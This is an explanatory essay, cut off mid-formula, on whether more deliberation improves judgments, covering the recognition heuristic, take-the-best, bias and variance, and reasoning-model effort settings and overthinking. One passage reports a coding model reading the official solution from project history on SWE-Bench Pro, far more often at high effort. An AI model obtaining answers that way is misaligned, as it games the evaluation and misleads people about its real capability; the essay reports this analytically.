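# When more deliberation makes judgments worse: simple heuristics, long chains of reasoning, and what they mean for oversight

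## What does it mean for more deliberation to make a judgment worse?

Deliberation is the time, steps or stated reasons that a person or a computer program spends on a judgment before giving it. Psychologists have long studied how much of it people need. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people with limited time and knowledge settle for options that are good enough. In the 1970s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman traced systematic errors to mental shortcuts of this kind. From the 1990s Gerd Gigerenzer and others defended these shortcuts, arguing that a heuristic, a simple rule that deliberately ignores some of the available information, can sometimes predict better than a method that uses all of it. A similar dispute now concerns language models, many of which write out long reasoning before they answer.

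### Three things called "more"

Suppose a doctor has to judge whether a patient's chest pain is a heart attack. She could order another blood test, spend ten more minutes on the results she already has, or write down her reasons before deciding. People would ordinarily call all three giving the case more thought, but only the last two are deliberation, because the blood test gives her new information. The extra ten minutes give her a chance to combine the facts she has differently or to catch a mistake. Writing down her reasons may draw her attention to whatever is easiest to put into words, which may not be what her judgment rested on.

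Having more information, taking more time and writing out reasons are different things, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others. The recognition heuristic, the rule of betting on the option one has heard of, is the best-known case where ignorance seems to help. Studies of it compare people who know different amounts, but don't test whether either group would have done better with more time. In an experiment on time pressure, everyone has the same facts and only the time differs, so it doesn't test the effect of knowing more. Writing out reasons also takes time, so if people who do it perform worse than people who answer at once, either the reasons or the delay could be the cause. Separating the two requires a comparison with people who waited just as long without writing.

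### Accuracy and calibration

"Worse" can mean less accurate or less well calibrated, where calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often she is right. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions, each with 90% confidence, and six come true. Her accuracy is 60%, so she is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A colleague who makes the same ten predictions at 60% confidence is equally accurate and, on this record, perfectly calibrated. Anyone deciding how much to stake on the forecasts is far better off with the colleague's numbers.

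Deliberation can move accuracy and calibration in opposite directions. For example, a forecaster might be right 60% of the time and claim 65%, then study for a week and be right 70% of the time but claim 90%. Her accuracy has improved by 10 points, but her overconfidence has grown from 5 points to 20. Good calibration isn't enough on its own either, since a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day will be well calibrated but won't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

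Even with only ten forecasts, a gap of 30 points would rarely arise by chance. If predictions made with 90% confidence came true nine times in ten, independently of each other, six or fewer out of ten would come true only about 1.3% of the time. Detecting differences of two or three points takes far bigger samples, which matters for several of the results on language models below.

### How a language model deliberates

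A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes probabilities for the next token from all the text so far, and the software picks a token and appends it. The model can therefore build on what it has already written, for example by writing out the product of two numbers and using it in the next line, instead of having to reach the final answer all at once. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and a single instance of it is called a trace.

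A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, or trace, before answering. Epoch AI, a research group, describes OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, as the first. Developers typically train such a model on example traces and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), the model typically defines the problem, breaks it into parts, and repeatedly rechecks and revises its work before deciding.

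Test-time compute is the wider term for the computation a model uses while answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) measures it by the number of tokens generated or reasoning paths explored. According to *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer can use the same amount serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several shorter ones. One long attempt is closer to a person thinking for longer, while parallel attempts are more like asking several people.

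Users control the amount of reasoning mainly through an effort setting. OpenAI's settings range from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and the company says a single response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Customers pay for those tokens and can see how many were used, but OpenAI does not return the raw text. An effort level does not set a fixed amount of reasoning. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and warns that the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on its predecessor. *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change from step to step, reports that similar labels often go with very different token counts in different model families, so "high" in one experiment may be closer to "medium" in another.

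The setting also combines the three kinds of "more". According to Anthropic, effort affects explanations and tool calls as well as thinking, and a tool call such as a web search can bring in new information. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks in which the project's history sometimes contains the official solution. GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the "xhigh" setting. When the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Part of what looked like a benefit of longer thought probably came from looking up the answer.

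### What deliberation normally buys

People expect thinking longer to improve a judgment, and it usually does. Suppose a disease affects one person in 500, and a test for it is correct 90% of the time for the sick and the healthy alike. The hasty answer is that someone who tests positive has a 90% chance of being ill. Working through the numbers corrects this without any new information. Among 5,000 people, 10 are ill and 9 of those test positive, but so do 499 of the 4,990 who are well. The chance of illness is therefore 9 in 508, or less than 2%.

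Reasoning models have meanwhile reached some results sooner than most people expected. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean have verified the proof.

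Such results do not isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because new models differ from old ones in many ways. Epoch AI tried to estimate that effect in 2025. It calculated that GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed roughly nine times as much computation in its initial training to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions. A similar comparison of two Claude models suggested that the special training and the longer thinking at answer time contributed about equally. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. It also found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it could compare, and very little on one that involves guessing where a photograph was taken.

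Running one model at several effort settings gives cleaner evidence. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scores GPT-6 Astra at 43 on low effort, 52 on medium, 55 on both high and xhigh, and 57 on max in its composite index of knowledge work, coding and science. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, shows accuracy rising with effort on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and code, while the average response on a mathematics competition grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. But when the same model worked as a coding agent, accuracy was only weakly related to effort. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tested it on 84 simulated scientific investigations, and it succeeded on 57 at maximum effort and 32 at the default. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of effort, because the limit on tokens per call was 24 times higher in the maximum-effort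 runs.

The effect of more deliberation depends on how hard the problem is. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested a small open model on 160 problems of finding the best explanation. High effort beat low effort by 69.2% to 53.8% on the third of the problems that people found hardest, but had no such advantage on the easiest third. Being able to check one's work probably matters too. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the total budget on FrontierMath from one million tokens to ten million and saw an average gain of 11.7 percentage points (±11.0) on twelve problems. On HealthBench, where models answer medical questions and get no test results to learn from, a far larger increase in the budget added 0.3 points. These budgets count what a model reads as well as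 what it writes, so they too combine information with deliberation.

### Where the curve turns down

In most of these studies, accuracy rises with more deliberation and then flattens. Once it flattens, extra reasoning is merely wasteful. Sun and colleagues found that, for SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, the average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. Researchers call reasoning that continues after it stops helping "overthinking". It becomes harmful when accuracy starts to fall and the model gets questions wrong that it would have got right with less reasoning. A sustained drop in accuracy as reasoning gets longer is called inverse scaling.

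Many test results show a possible downturn, but they are hard to interpret. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a test of writing computer games, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 7 of 47 tasks at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum, using on average about 38,000, 138,000 and 189,000 reasoning tokens. One task fewer is no evidence of harm, and the model passed a larger share of the individual checks at maximum effort than at high. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol completed 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, losing eight tasks and gaining five. They ran each task once per setting. If each of those thirteen tasks had been equally likely to flip either way, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) lists further drops at maximum effort, including one for DeepSeek V4 Pro on graduate-level science questions and one for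 GPT-5.2 on programming problems.

The curve need not be smooth at its lower end either. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. In the standard test setup, the model scored 35.2% with effort set to "none", 17.5% at low and 62.7% at max. In a second setup, which preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Keeping earlier reasoning available seems to have mattered much more on these games than producing more of it.

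An average can also rise while particular judgments get worse. When Sun and colleagues moved a model called Inkling from low to medium effort on a set of science questions, it solved 16 more overall but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low effort. Some such reversals are due to luck, but either way, the average is only a guide to what will happen when a user asks a single question.

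Some scoring methods hide a downturn. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and gave credit if any of them was correct, so their curves cannot fall, even when a model abandons a right answer. When they counted only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. Crediting any correct submission is useful for measuring what a model is capable of, but someone who has to act on the model's final answer needs a score based on the last submission.

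Question difficulty also confounds comparisons between long and short traces. Hard questions lead to both longer traces and more wrong answers, so length and error could be correlated even if every additional token helped. In the study of explanation problems, for example, the model wrote more tokens on the items that took people longer to answer. To show that deliberation itself makes judgments worse, an experimenter has to vary the amount of deliberation on the same questions while holding the information fixed.

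## Can people who know less make better forecasts?

In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Goldstein asked students whether Detroit or Milwaukee has the larger population. About 60% of the Americans correctly chose Detroit, compared with 90% of a similar group of Germans. In 2009 a BBC radio show asked its listeners the same question, and 65% in New York and 82% in London answered correctly. *The recognition heuristic* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 2011) reports both results and treats the BBC's as an informal replication.

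Many of the Germans had presumably heard of Detroit but not of Milwaukee, and chose the city they recognised. The Americans had heard of both, so they had to rely on other, less dependable knowledge. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, called the Germans' strategy the recognition heuristic. A person who has heard of only one of two things infers that it scores higher on whatever the question is about, such as population.

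One pair of cities can't show that ignorance helps in general. Pairing a small place that is famous for something other than its size, such as Chernobyl, with a larger town that few foreigners have heard of could produce the opposite result. Gigerenzer and Goldstein accept this and say that the rule requires a fair sample of pairs. When they asked audiences outside the United States the Detroit question, some people who had never heard of Milwaukee chose it anyway because they suspected a trick.

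The rule works when something in a person's surroundings links fame to the quantity in question. Newspapers write more about big cities and successful athletes, so people are more likely to have heard of them. Pachur and Biele (2007), in *Forecasting from ignorance*, measured these links before Euro 2004, the European soccer championship. The more often German print media mentioned a country together with soccer, the more participants had heard of its team (a rank correlation of 0.94) and the higher the team stood in the official world ranking (0.77). Without such a link, recognition doesn't help. Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite a study of Swiss cities in which recognition gave the right answer 86% of the time for which city had the larger population, but only 51% of the time for distance from the center of Switzerland. The participants seem to have sensed the difference, since they followed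 recognition in 89% of the population questions and 54% of the distance questions.

### When should knowing less help?

Goldstein and Gigerenzer worked out how accurate a person should be if she follows this rule whenever she can. Suppose a quiz draws pairs at random from N objects, of which she recognises n. If she recognises exactly one object in a pair, she picks it and is right with probability a, the recognition validity. If she recognises both, she uses whatever else she knows and is right with probability b, the knowledge validity. If she recognises neither, she guesses and is right half the time.

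The chance that she recognises the first object drawn but not the second is n/N × (N − n)/(N − 1). The opposite order is equally likely, which is why the first term below has a factor of 2. Similar reasoning gives the chances of recognising neither object and of recognising both, so her expected accuracy is:

f(n) = 2 × (n/N) × ((N − n)/(N − 1)) × a + ((N − n)/N) × ((N − n − 1)/(N − 1)) × ½ + (n/N) × ((n − 1)/(N − 1)) × b

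If there are 100 cities, a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, a person who recognises 60 cities will know exactly one city in 48.5% of pairs, neither in 15.8% and both in 35.8%. Her expected accuracy is therefore 0.485 × 0.8 + 0.158 × 0.5 + 0.358 × 0.6, or about 68%. A person who recognises all 100 can never use the heuristic and scores 60%. Someone who recognises only 20 also scores about 60%, and someone who recognises none scores 50%. With these values, 60 is the best number of cities to recognise.

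To see why the effect requires a > b, suppose that the person who recognises all 100 cities forgets one name. That city appears in 2% of the pairs, which she used to answer from knowledge with 60% accuracy and now answers by recognition with 80% accuracy. Her overall score rises by 2% of the difference, or 0.4 percentage points. For N objects the change is (2/N) × (a − b), which is positive only if a exceeds b. If b is at least as large as a, and recognition is no worse than guessing, the predicted accuracy never falls as n increases.

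This argument assumes that a and b stay the same however many objects a person recognises. Under this assumption, forgetting one city's name doesn't change how much she knows about the others, and an expert who recognises every city is no better than a novice at comparing two familiar cities. Much of the later dispute is about this assumption.

Even when the assumption holds, the advantage can be small. Pachur (2010), in *Recognition-based inference*, calculates that with a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, the best level of partial ignorance beats full recognition by only 2.6 percentage points. A researcher would need roughly 4,800 independent answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size with a conventional significance test. A study of a few dozen people is therefore weak evidence, whether it finds no effect or a small advantage for those who know less.

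### How well does recognition predict sport?

Sports results are a harder test of the rule than city sizes, because a player's form can change faster than his fame. In *Who will win Wimbledon?*, Serwe and Frings (2006) used the rule to predict men's matches at the 2003 tennis tournament. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Serwe and Frings expected it to fail, partly because people hear most about players from their own country. They asked amateur tennis players and students which competitors they had heard of, ranked the competitors by how many people recognised them, and predicted that the better-known player would win each match. These predictions did at least as well as those based on the official rankings.

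Scheibehenne and Bröder (2007), in *Predicting Wimbledon 2005 tennis results by mere player name recognition*, repeated the exercise two years later with 79 amateur players and 105 laypeople. A ranking based on how many participants recognized each player's name predicted the winner in 70% of matches, at least as many as the official rankings and the tournament's seedings, but fewer than betting odds.

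*The wisdom of ignorant crowds* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2011) reanalyzed the two tennis tournaments and Euro 2004, and added new studies of the 2006 World Cup and Euro 2008. The soccer analyses included only group matches that had a winner, since the heuristic can't predict a draw. Hardly anyone can say whether they have heard of the Bolivian team or merely know that Bolivia must have one, so in the new studies Herzog and Hertwig also asked about individual players and ranked teams by the average share of their players that people recognised. The table shows the percentage of matches that each method predicted correctly.

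| Tournament | Matches | People asked | Recognition | Official rankings | Betting odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wimbledon 2003 | 96 | 29 amateur players | 72% | 66–68% | 79% |
| Wimbledon 2003 | 96 | 96 students | 64% | 66–68% | 79% |
| Euro 2004 | 16 | 121 people in Berlin | 66% | 75% | 75% |
| Wimbledon 2005 | 127 | 79 amateur players | 68% | 69–70% | 79% |
| Wimbledon 2005 | 127 | 105 laypeople | 67% | 69–70% | 79% |
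| World Cup 2006 | 37 | 113 people in Basel | 84% (players) | 70% | 95% |
| Euro 2008 | 21 | 517 people online, in three groups | 60–69% (teams), 62% (players) | 57% | 64% |

Recognition did about as well as the official rankings overall, better in some tournaments and worse in others. Most of the differences are small. At Wimbledon 2003, the amateurs' recognition predicted about six more matches correctly than the weaker ranking, and at Euro 2004 a single match changes accuracy by six percentage points. Betting odds are harder to beat because bookmakers can adjust them for news until the match starts. Recognition beat the odds only once, at Euro 2008, when the international group's knowledge of team names predicted one more match correctly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and player-name recognition typically achieved about three quarters of the odds' improvement over that.

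Herzog and Hertwig also tested whether recognition adds information to the other methods. They converted each method's predictions for the tennis matches into probabilities and scored them by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. On matches not used for fitting, adding recognition to the official rankings improved the score from 0.212 to 0.204. Adding it to the bookmakers' odds slightly worsened the score, from 0.158 to 0.161. Public familiarity with players seems to provide information that is missing from the rankings but already reflected in the odds.

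### The crowd and its members

These results show that recognition can predict well, but not that people who know less will beat people who know more. The Wimbledon data suggest the opposite. In 2005, the median layperson had heard of 8% of the competitors and could use the heuristic in only 11% of matches. It was right in 70% of those, but if she tossed a coin for the rest, her expected score would be 51%. The median amateur player had heard of half the competitors and could use the heuristic in 40% of matches, which gives an expected score of 59%. This calculation assumes that the amateurs guessed whenever they had heard of both players, so it leaves out anything else they knew about tennis.

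The pooled forecast from the same laypeople got 67% right. Part of the improvement comes from being able to predict more matches. One person has either heard of a player or not, but a group's recognition rates can be 10% for one player and 40% for another, so the group can predict nearly every match. Pooling also cancels errors. Someone may know a player's name because of a scandal, or because it resembles a neighbor's, but other people are unlikely to make the same mistake. Herzog and Hertwig checked this on Euro 2008 by comparing each participant's recognition of players with the pooled ranking, using only the matches that participant could predict. The pooled ranking was more accurate than the individual's recognition for 72% to 79% of people, depending on the group.

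A ranking built from 105 people's memories contains much more information than any one of them has, so its success doesn't show that less information beats more. Its success is still a good reason to ask a crowd when rankings and odds are missing or untrustworthy. The method needs some people not to have heard of some players, because if everyone has heard of every player, all the recognition rates are 100% and the ranking is useless. A forecaster could avoid that problem by asking experts a more detailed question, such as how good each player is.

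### Do people who know less actually do better?

Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave two main demonstrations of the less-is-more effect, the finding that a judge with less information is more accurate than one with more. In the first, students at the University of Chicago did slightly better at comparing the populations of German cities than of American ones, although they had heard of only about half of the German cities. This result is hard to interpret because the German set may have been easier. The second is a cleaner test because it followed the same people answering about the same country. German participants gradually learned to recognise the names of unfamiliar American cities over four weeks, and their accuracy fell significantly between the first week and the last.

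Other studies compare people with different amounts of knowledge about the same subject. Ayton, Önkal and McReynolds (2011), in *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, asked 54 British students who followed soccer and 50 Turkish students to predict 32 matches in the FA Cup, an English knockout competition. The Turkish students were completely unfamiliar with at least one of the teams in 82% of cases. When they were familiar with exactly one, they chose it 95% of the time. Despite knowing less, they did almost as well as the British students. The median Turkish student predicted 62.5% of the matches correctly and the median British student 65.6%, a difference of one match.

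Knowing less was a bigger disadvantage at Euro 2004. Pachur and Biele compared 121 laypeople recruited in Berlin with 20 soccer experts found through the sports desks of German newspapers and broadcasters. The experts were right about 77% of the matches that had a winner, and the laypeople about 65%. The formula would not predict an advantage for the laypeople, because the experts' knowledge validity (0.77) was higher than the laypeople's recognition validity (0.71).

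Within the lay group, though, the formula does predict a less-is-more effect, because recognition validity averaged 0.71 and knowledge validity only 0.60. But when Pachur and Biele looked at the people who nearly always followed recognition, together with those who had heard of every team, they found that accuracy rose with the number of teams a person recognised (a correlation of 0.34).

Results from other studies are mixed. Pachur describes one in which people who had heard of more than 100 ice hockey players were no better than relatively ignorant participants at saying which of two players had scored more career points, and their estimated accuracy fell at the highest levels of recognition. In another study, people were significantly better at picking the richest of a set of Britons when they did not recognise everyone in it. But Germans judged the sizes of German cities more accurately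 than those of Belgian or Italian ones, even though choosing the only foreign city they recognised in a pair was correct more often than using their knowledge to choose between two German cities they recognised.

Evidence from recent tournaments is thin. For a master's degree, Lundgren (2022) wrote *Using Recognition Data from Viennese Park-goers to Forecast UEFA Euro 2020 Football*, which grouped people by how much they said they knew about the sport, how often they watched it and how many players they recognised. In all three groupings, forecasts based on player names improved as knowledge increased, but forecasts based on team names showed no clear trend. The most knowledgeable groups matched the official rankings or came close to them. Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable test on the 2026 World Cup.

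### Why the effect is hard to find

Pachur explains these results by arguing that the formula's key assumption, that b stays the same as n rises, is usually false. People who recognise more objects also tend to know more about them, so b rises with n. In the worked example above, the person who recognised 60 cities scored 68% and the person who recognised all 100 scored 60%, because both had a knowledge validity of 0.6. If the better-informed person can compare two familiar cities with 70% accuracy, she scores 70% and no longer does worse than the other person, even though a, at 0.8, is still higher than her b.

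Pachur found this pattern in nine of ten existing data sets, which covered sports, city populations, company profits and music sales. The correlation between the number of objects people recognised and their knowledge validity was mostly between 0.1 and 0.25. Recognition validity was less consistent. In six data sets it rose as people recognised more objects, and in four it fell. It can fall because most cities are small and similar in size, so a person who has heard of many of them will often compare places where fame is a poor guide to population.

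He then simulated people who learn to recognise 100 objects one at a time, with a averaging 0.8 and b averaging 0.7. He tried 121 combinations of how strongly a and b were each correlated with n, and ran each combination 100,000 times. The correlation between b and n mattered far more than the one between a and n. When b rose with n, less-is-more effects became smaller and rarer, and favorable changes in a could not make up for even a modest rise in b.

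The frequency of the effect is the share of all pairs of knowledge levels at which the less knowledgeable person does better. Applying the correlations from the ten real data sets reduced the predicted frequency in every one, by between 2% and 92%. For the hockey data, it fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. These are predictions from a model, and they don't rule out a larger effect in a setting nobody has studied. But they explain how recognition can be a better guide than knowledge on average while the people who know most still make the best forecasts.

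The same analysis may explain why Goldstein and Gigerenzer's four-week experiment succeeded. Participants learned names without learning much about the cities, so n increased while b probably changed little. Outside the laboratory, people who learn the name of a city or a tennis player usually learn some facts about it too. The effect is most likely when they learn only the name, for example when advertising makes it familiar without giving any useful information.

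### Do people ignore what else they know?

Goldstein and Gigerenzer also claimed that people who use the heuristic ignore everything else they know about the recognised object. Psychologists call such a strategy noncompensatory, because other evidence cannot compensate for the one fact that decides the choice. To test the claim, Goldstein and Gigerenzer taught participants that in 78% of pairs, a city with a major soccer team is larger than one without. Participants then had to pick the larger of two cities, one they recognised and knew had no team, and one they had never heard of. They still chose the recognised city 92% of the time.

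Later experiments gave less clear results. In one, researchers told German participants whether some American cities had an international airport, which is a strong clue to size. Participants chose the recognised city in 98% of cases when told it had an airport, 95% when told nothing and 82% when told it had no airport. The researchers concluded that people weigh recognition against other evidence. Gigerenzer and Goldstein drew a different conclusion from the individual data. Most participants chose the recognised city in 97% to 100% of cases even when told it had no airport. A minority, who seemed to be guessing or using some other strategy, lowered the average.

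Both readings can be partly right, since some people may ignore the extra evidence while others use it. A person may also pick a recognised city because she knows it has a large port, so her choice doesn't prove that recognition was the reason. In one experiment that Gigerenzer and Goldstein discuss, participants chose the recognised city 82% of the time when it was the right answer and 76% of the time when it was wrong, which suggests that some of them were using further knowledge. Gigerenzer and Goldstein reply that critics rarely say exactly how people combine the evidence. They cite a study of election forecasts that tested five models in which people weigh recognition against other facts. None of the five predicted people's judgments better than the simple heuristic.

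The sports data pose a more direct challenge. After the Turkish students had made their forecasts, Ayton and colleagues showed them the half-time scores of 19 matches. When the score favored the team a student recognized, the student chose that team in all 117 cases. When it favored the unfamiliar team, the student stayed with the recognized one in only 25 of 42 cases. Thirteen students made the 17 switches, so a few unusual people can't account for them. However, the students were not significantly more or less accurate with the half-time scores (60.0% correct) than without them (62.5%).

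Gigerenzer and Goldstein reply that experiments of this kind fall outside the heuristic's domain. They proposed it for cases where people search their own memories, have learned the names in ordinary life, and can use recognition as a good guide. In these experiments, the experimenter supplies the half-time score, which tells people something about the unrecognised team that memory could not. Ayton and colleagues point out that Goldstein and Gigerenzer's own soccer-team experiment also supplied the decisive fact, though only about the recognised city. The restriction makes sense for a theory of memory, but it excludes much real forecasting, in which people have a league table or a news report in front of them.

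The dispute matters less for forecasters than for psychologists. A forecaster who ranks players by how many people have heard of them applies the rule mechanically, and Herzog and Hertwig note that the rule's accuracy doesn't depend on how laypeople make their own judgments. The dispute matters more for the less-is-more effect, which shrinks and can disappear if people weigh recognition against other knowledge instead of relying on recognition alone, according to work Pachur cites.

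None of these sports researchers varied how long people had to think. The closest evidence on deliberation comes from experiments that Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite, in which people relied on recognition more often under time pressure, probably because they recognize a name before they recall any facts about it. With more time, they can recall facts that change their answer, which helps only if those facts are a more reliable guide than recognition.

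## Why can ignoring information or taking fewer steps help?

The recognition heuristic doesn't help someone who has heard of both options. For that case, Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed take-the-best in 1996, a rule that bases each choice on a single fact. Its success on real data led to a statistical explanation of how ignoring information can improve predictions. Taking fewer steps can help for a separate reason, which is that mistakes build up over a long procedure.

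### Take-the-best

Suppose a person has to say which of two cities is larger and knows several yes-or-no facts about each, such as whether it has a university. Psychologists call these facts cues. She can estimate how reliable a cue is from cities whose sizes she knows. If she knows of 20 pairs in which only one city has a university, and that city is larger in 18 of them, the cue has a validity of 90%. Suppose having an airport has a validity of 80% and being a state capital 70%.

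Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, break take-the-best into three rules:

1. Search through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
3. Choose the option that this cue favors.

If both cities have a university, that cue doesn't distinguish them, so she moves on to airports. If only the first city has an airport, she chooses it and stops. She never finds out that the second city is a state capital, and she would make the same choice even if ten more cues favored the second city.

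Two other methods use all the cues. Tallying counts how many cues favor each option and treats them all equally. In this example the airport favors one city and the state capital the other, so she would have to guess. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gives each cue a weight and adds up the results. It also accounts for overlap between cues. If nearly every city with an airport also has a university, knowing both facts is not much better than knowing one.

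Take-the-best ignores less information than it seems to, because ranking the cues requires past data on all of them. It leaves out information by stopping its search once one cue settles the choice, and by ranking the cues without accounting for how they overlap.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the three methods in 1999 on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. The table shows the averages.

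| Method | Cues looked up per choice | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |

Regression was the best method on the data used for fitting and the worst on new data. Some of its weights reflected accidents of the sample, a problem called overfitting. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked audiences to guess, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression. It actually did slightly better. On one of the best-known data sets, the populations of 83 German cities, its lead was only 72.2% to 71.9%.

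Gigerenzer and Brighton later compared take-the-best on the city data with a version that accounts for overlap between cues by recalculating each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. This version was less accurate on new cities, falling to about the level of several machine-learning methods that take-the-best had beaten. Both versions stop at the first cue that separates the options, so stopping early can't explain the difference. Take-the-best did better because it didn't try to estimate how the cues overlap.

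### Bias, variance and noise

Why would it help to leave out something true about the world? Statisticians answer by splitting a method's average squared error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias and variance describe the answers a method gives when applied to many different samples of the same size. Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average answer. Variance is how much its answers differ from one sample to the next. Noise is the unpredictability of the outcome itself, which no method can remove.

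For example, suppose a new employee wants to predict how long her trip to work will take. Trips average 33 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, but she doesn't know this. She could use the average of her trips so far, which has no bias and a variance of 100/n after n trips. Or she could always predict 30 minutes, the figure a colleague gave her. That prediction never changes, so it has no variance, but it is 3 minutes too low, for a squared bias of 9. The noise is 100 in both cases.

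After 5 trips, her own average has an expected squared error of 20 + 100 = 120, and the colleague's figure has 9 + 100 = 109. After 25 trips, her average is better, at 104. The colleague's figure is more accurate for the first 11 trips. If the trips were twice as variable, it would be more accurate for the first 44. A biased rule therefore does better when the data are few or noisy, if its bias is small enough.

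Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with curves fitted to London's daily temperatures in 2000. They drew samples of 30 days and fitted polynomials, which can bend more often as their degree rises. Curves of higher degree matched the sample more closely, but a curve of degree 4 predicted the other days best. They then invented a place whose true temperature pattern was a curve of degree 3. With 30 noisy observations, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true pattern given enough data.

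Some retail managers treat a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase. In one study, this rule predicted which customers were inactive better than a sophisticated statistical model did. The explanation may be similar, as Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) point out that the rule probably has high bias but only one number to estimate.

Simple rules don't always have low variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a more careful version of it in two artificial environments where they knew the true pattern. Take-the-best did better in one and worse in the other. It had no bias in either, and variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both. Whether a simple rule wins depends on the environment and the sample size as well as on the rule.

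### Is it better to discard information or to give it less weight?

The employee could also predict the midpoint between her own average and her colleague's 30 minutes. This halves the bias to 1.5 minutes and cuts the variance to a quarter. Leaving out the noise, her error after 5 trips is 2.25 + 5 = 7.25, compared with 9 for the colleague's figure and 20 for her own average. After 25 trips it is 3.25, compared with 9 and 4. The midpoint, which uses both figures, has the lowest error in both cases.

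Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, make this objection in general form. In Bayesian statistics, a forecaster starts with a prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing the data, and revises it as data arrive. The stronger the prior, the less the data change it. They built a model whose prior pulls the weights of all the cues toward zero. With a very weak prior, the model is close to ordinary regression. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights shrink but become equal relative to each other, so the model makes the same choices as tallying. In a second model, the prior controls how much the overlap between cues counts. At infinite strength, the model ignores overlap and, with a suitable decision rule, becomes take-the-best.

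Each heuristic is therefore one end of a range that has regression at the other. Parpart and colleagues tested the whole range on the same 20 data sets, and in every one the most accurate model was somewhere in the middle. For the model that leads to tallying, this was true whether they trained it on 10, 20 or 115 pairs. Sample size did affect whether a heuristic beat regression. In predicting which of two houses had sold for more, take-the-best was more accurate than regression after training on 20 pairs, but less accurate after training on 100.

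They also found that ordinary regression beat tallying when they gave both methods the direction of each cue in advance, for example that an extra bedroom raises a house's price. Much of tallying's earlier lead therefore seems to have come from cases where regression learned the wrong direction from a small sample.

Gigerenzer and Brighton had argued that in these situations people would gain nothing from more complex strategies, even if getting information and computing took no effort. The results of Parpart and colleagues are strong evidence against that. But their result is about the best strength of prior, which they found by measuring accuracy on test data at many strengths. A real forecaster has to choose a strength before she knows the answers, though her choice doesn't need to be perfect. After 5 trips, the employee would beat her colleague's figure by giving her own average any weight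 up to 62%, but she would do worse than the colleague's figure if she gave her own average a weight of 90%. Parpart and colleagues also accept that people may be unable to do the calculations for the intermediate models, in which case heuristics could be a practical approximation.

Take-the-best outperformed a method that relies too heavily on small samples. Someone with a computer can usually do better than either method by using all the cues and limiting how much a small sample can change the cues' weights. Using only the best cue may lose little accuracy when a person has to decide without a computer.

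### Mistakes that build up

In the contest over 20 data sets, a computer carried out every method without mistakes. People and language models do make mistakes when they follow a procedure, and the number of steps affects how many they make. Adding seven numbers two at a time is easier than adding them all at once, but it takes six steps, and each step is another chance to miscopy a number or lose one's place.

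Suppose a task can be split into N equal steps, and each step fails with probability

0.01 + 0.002 × (16/N)²

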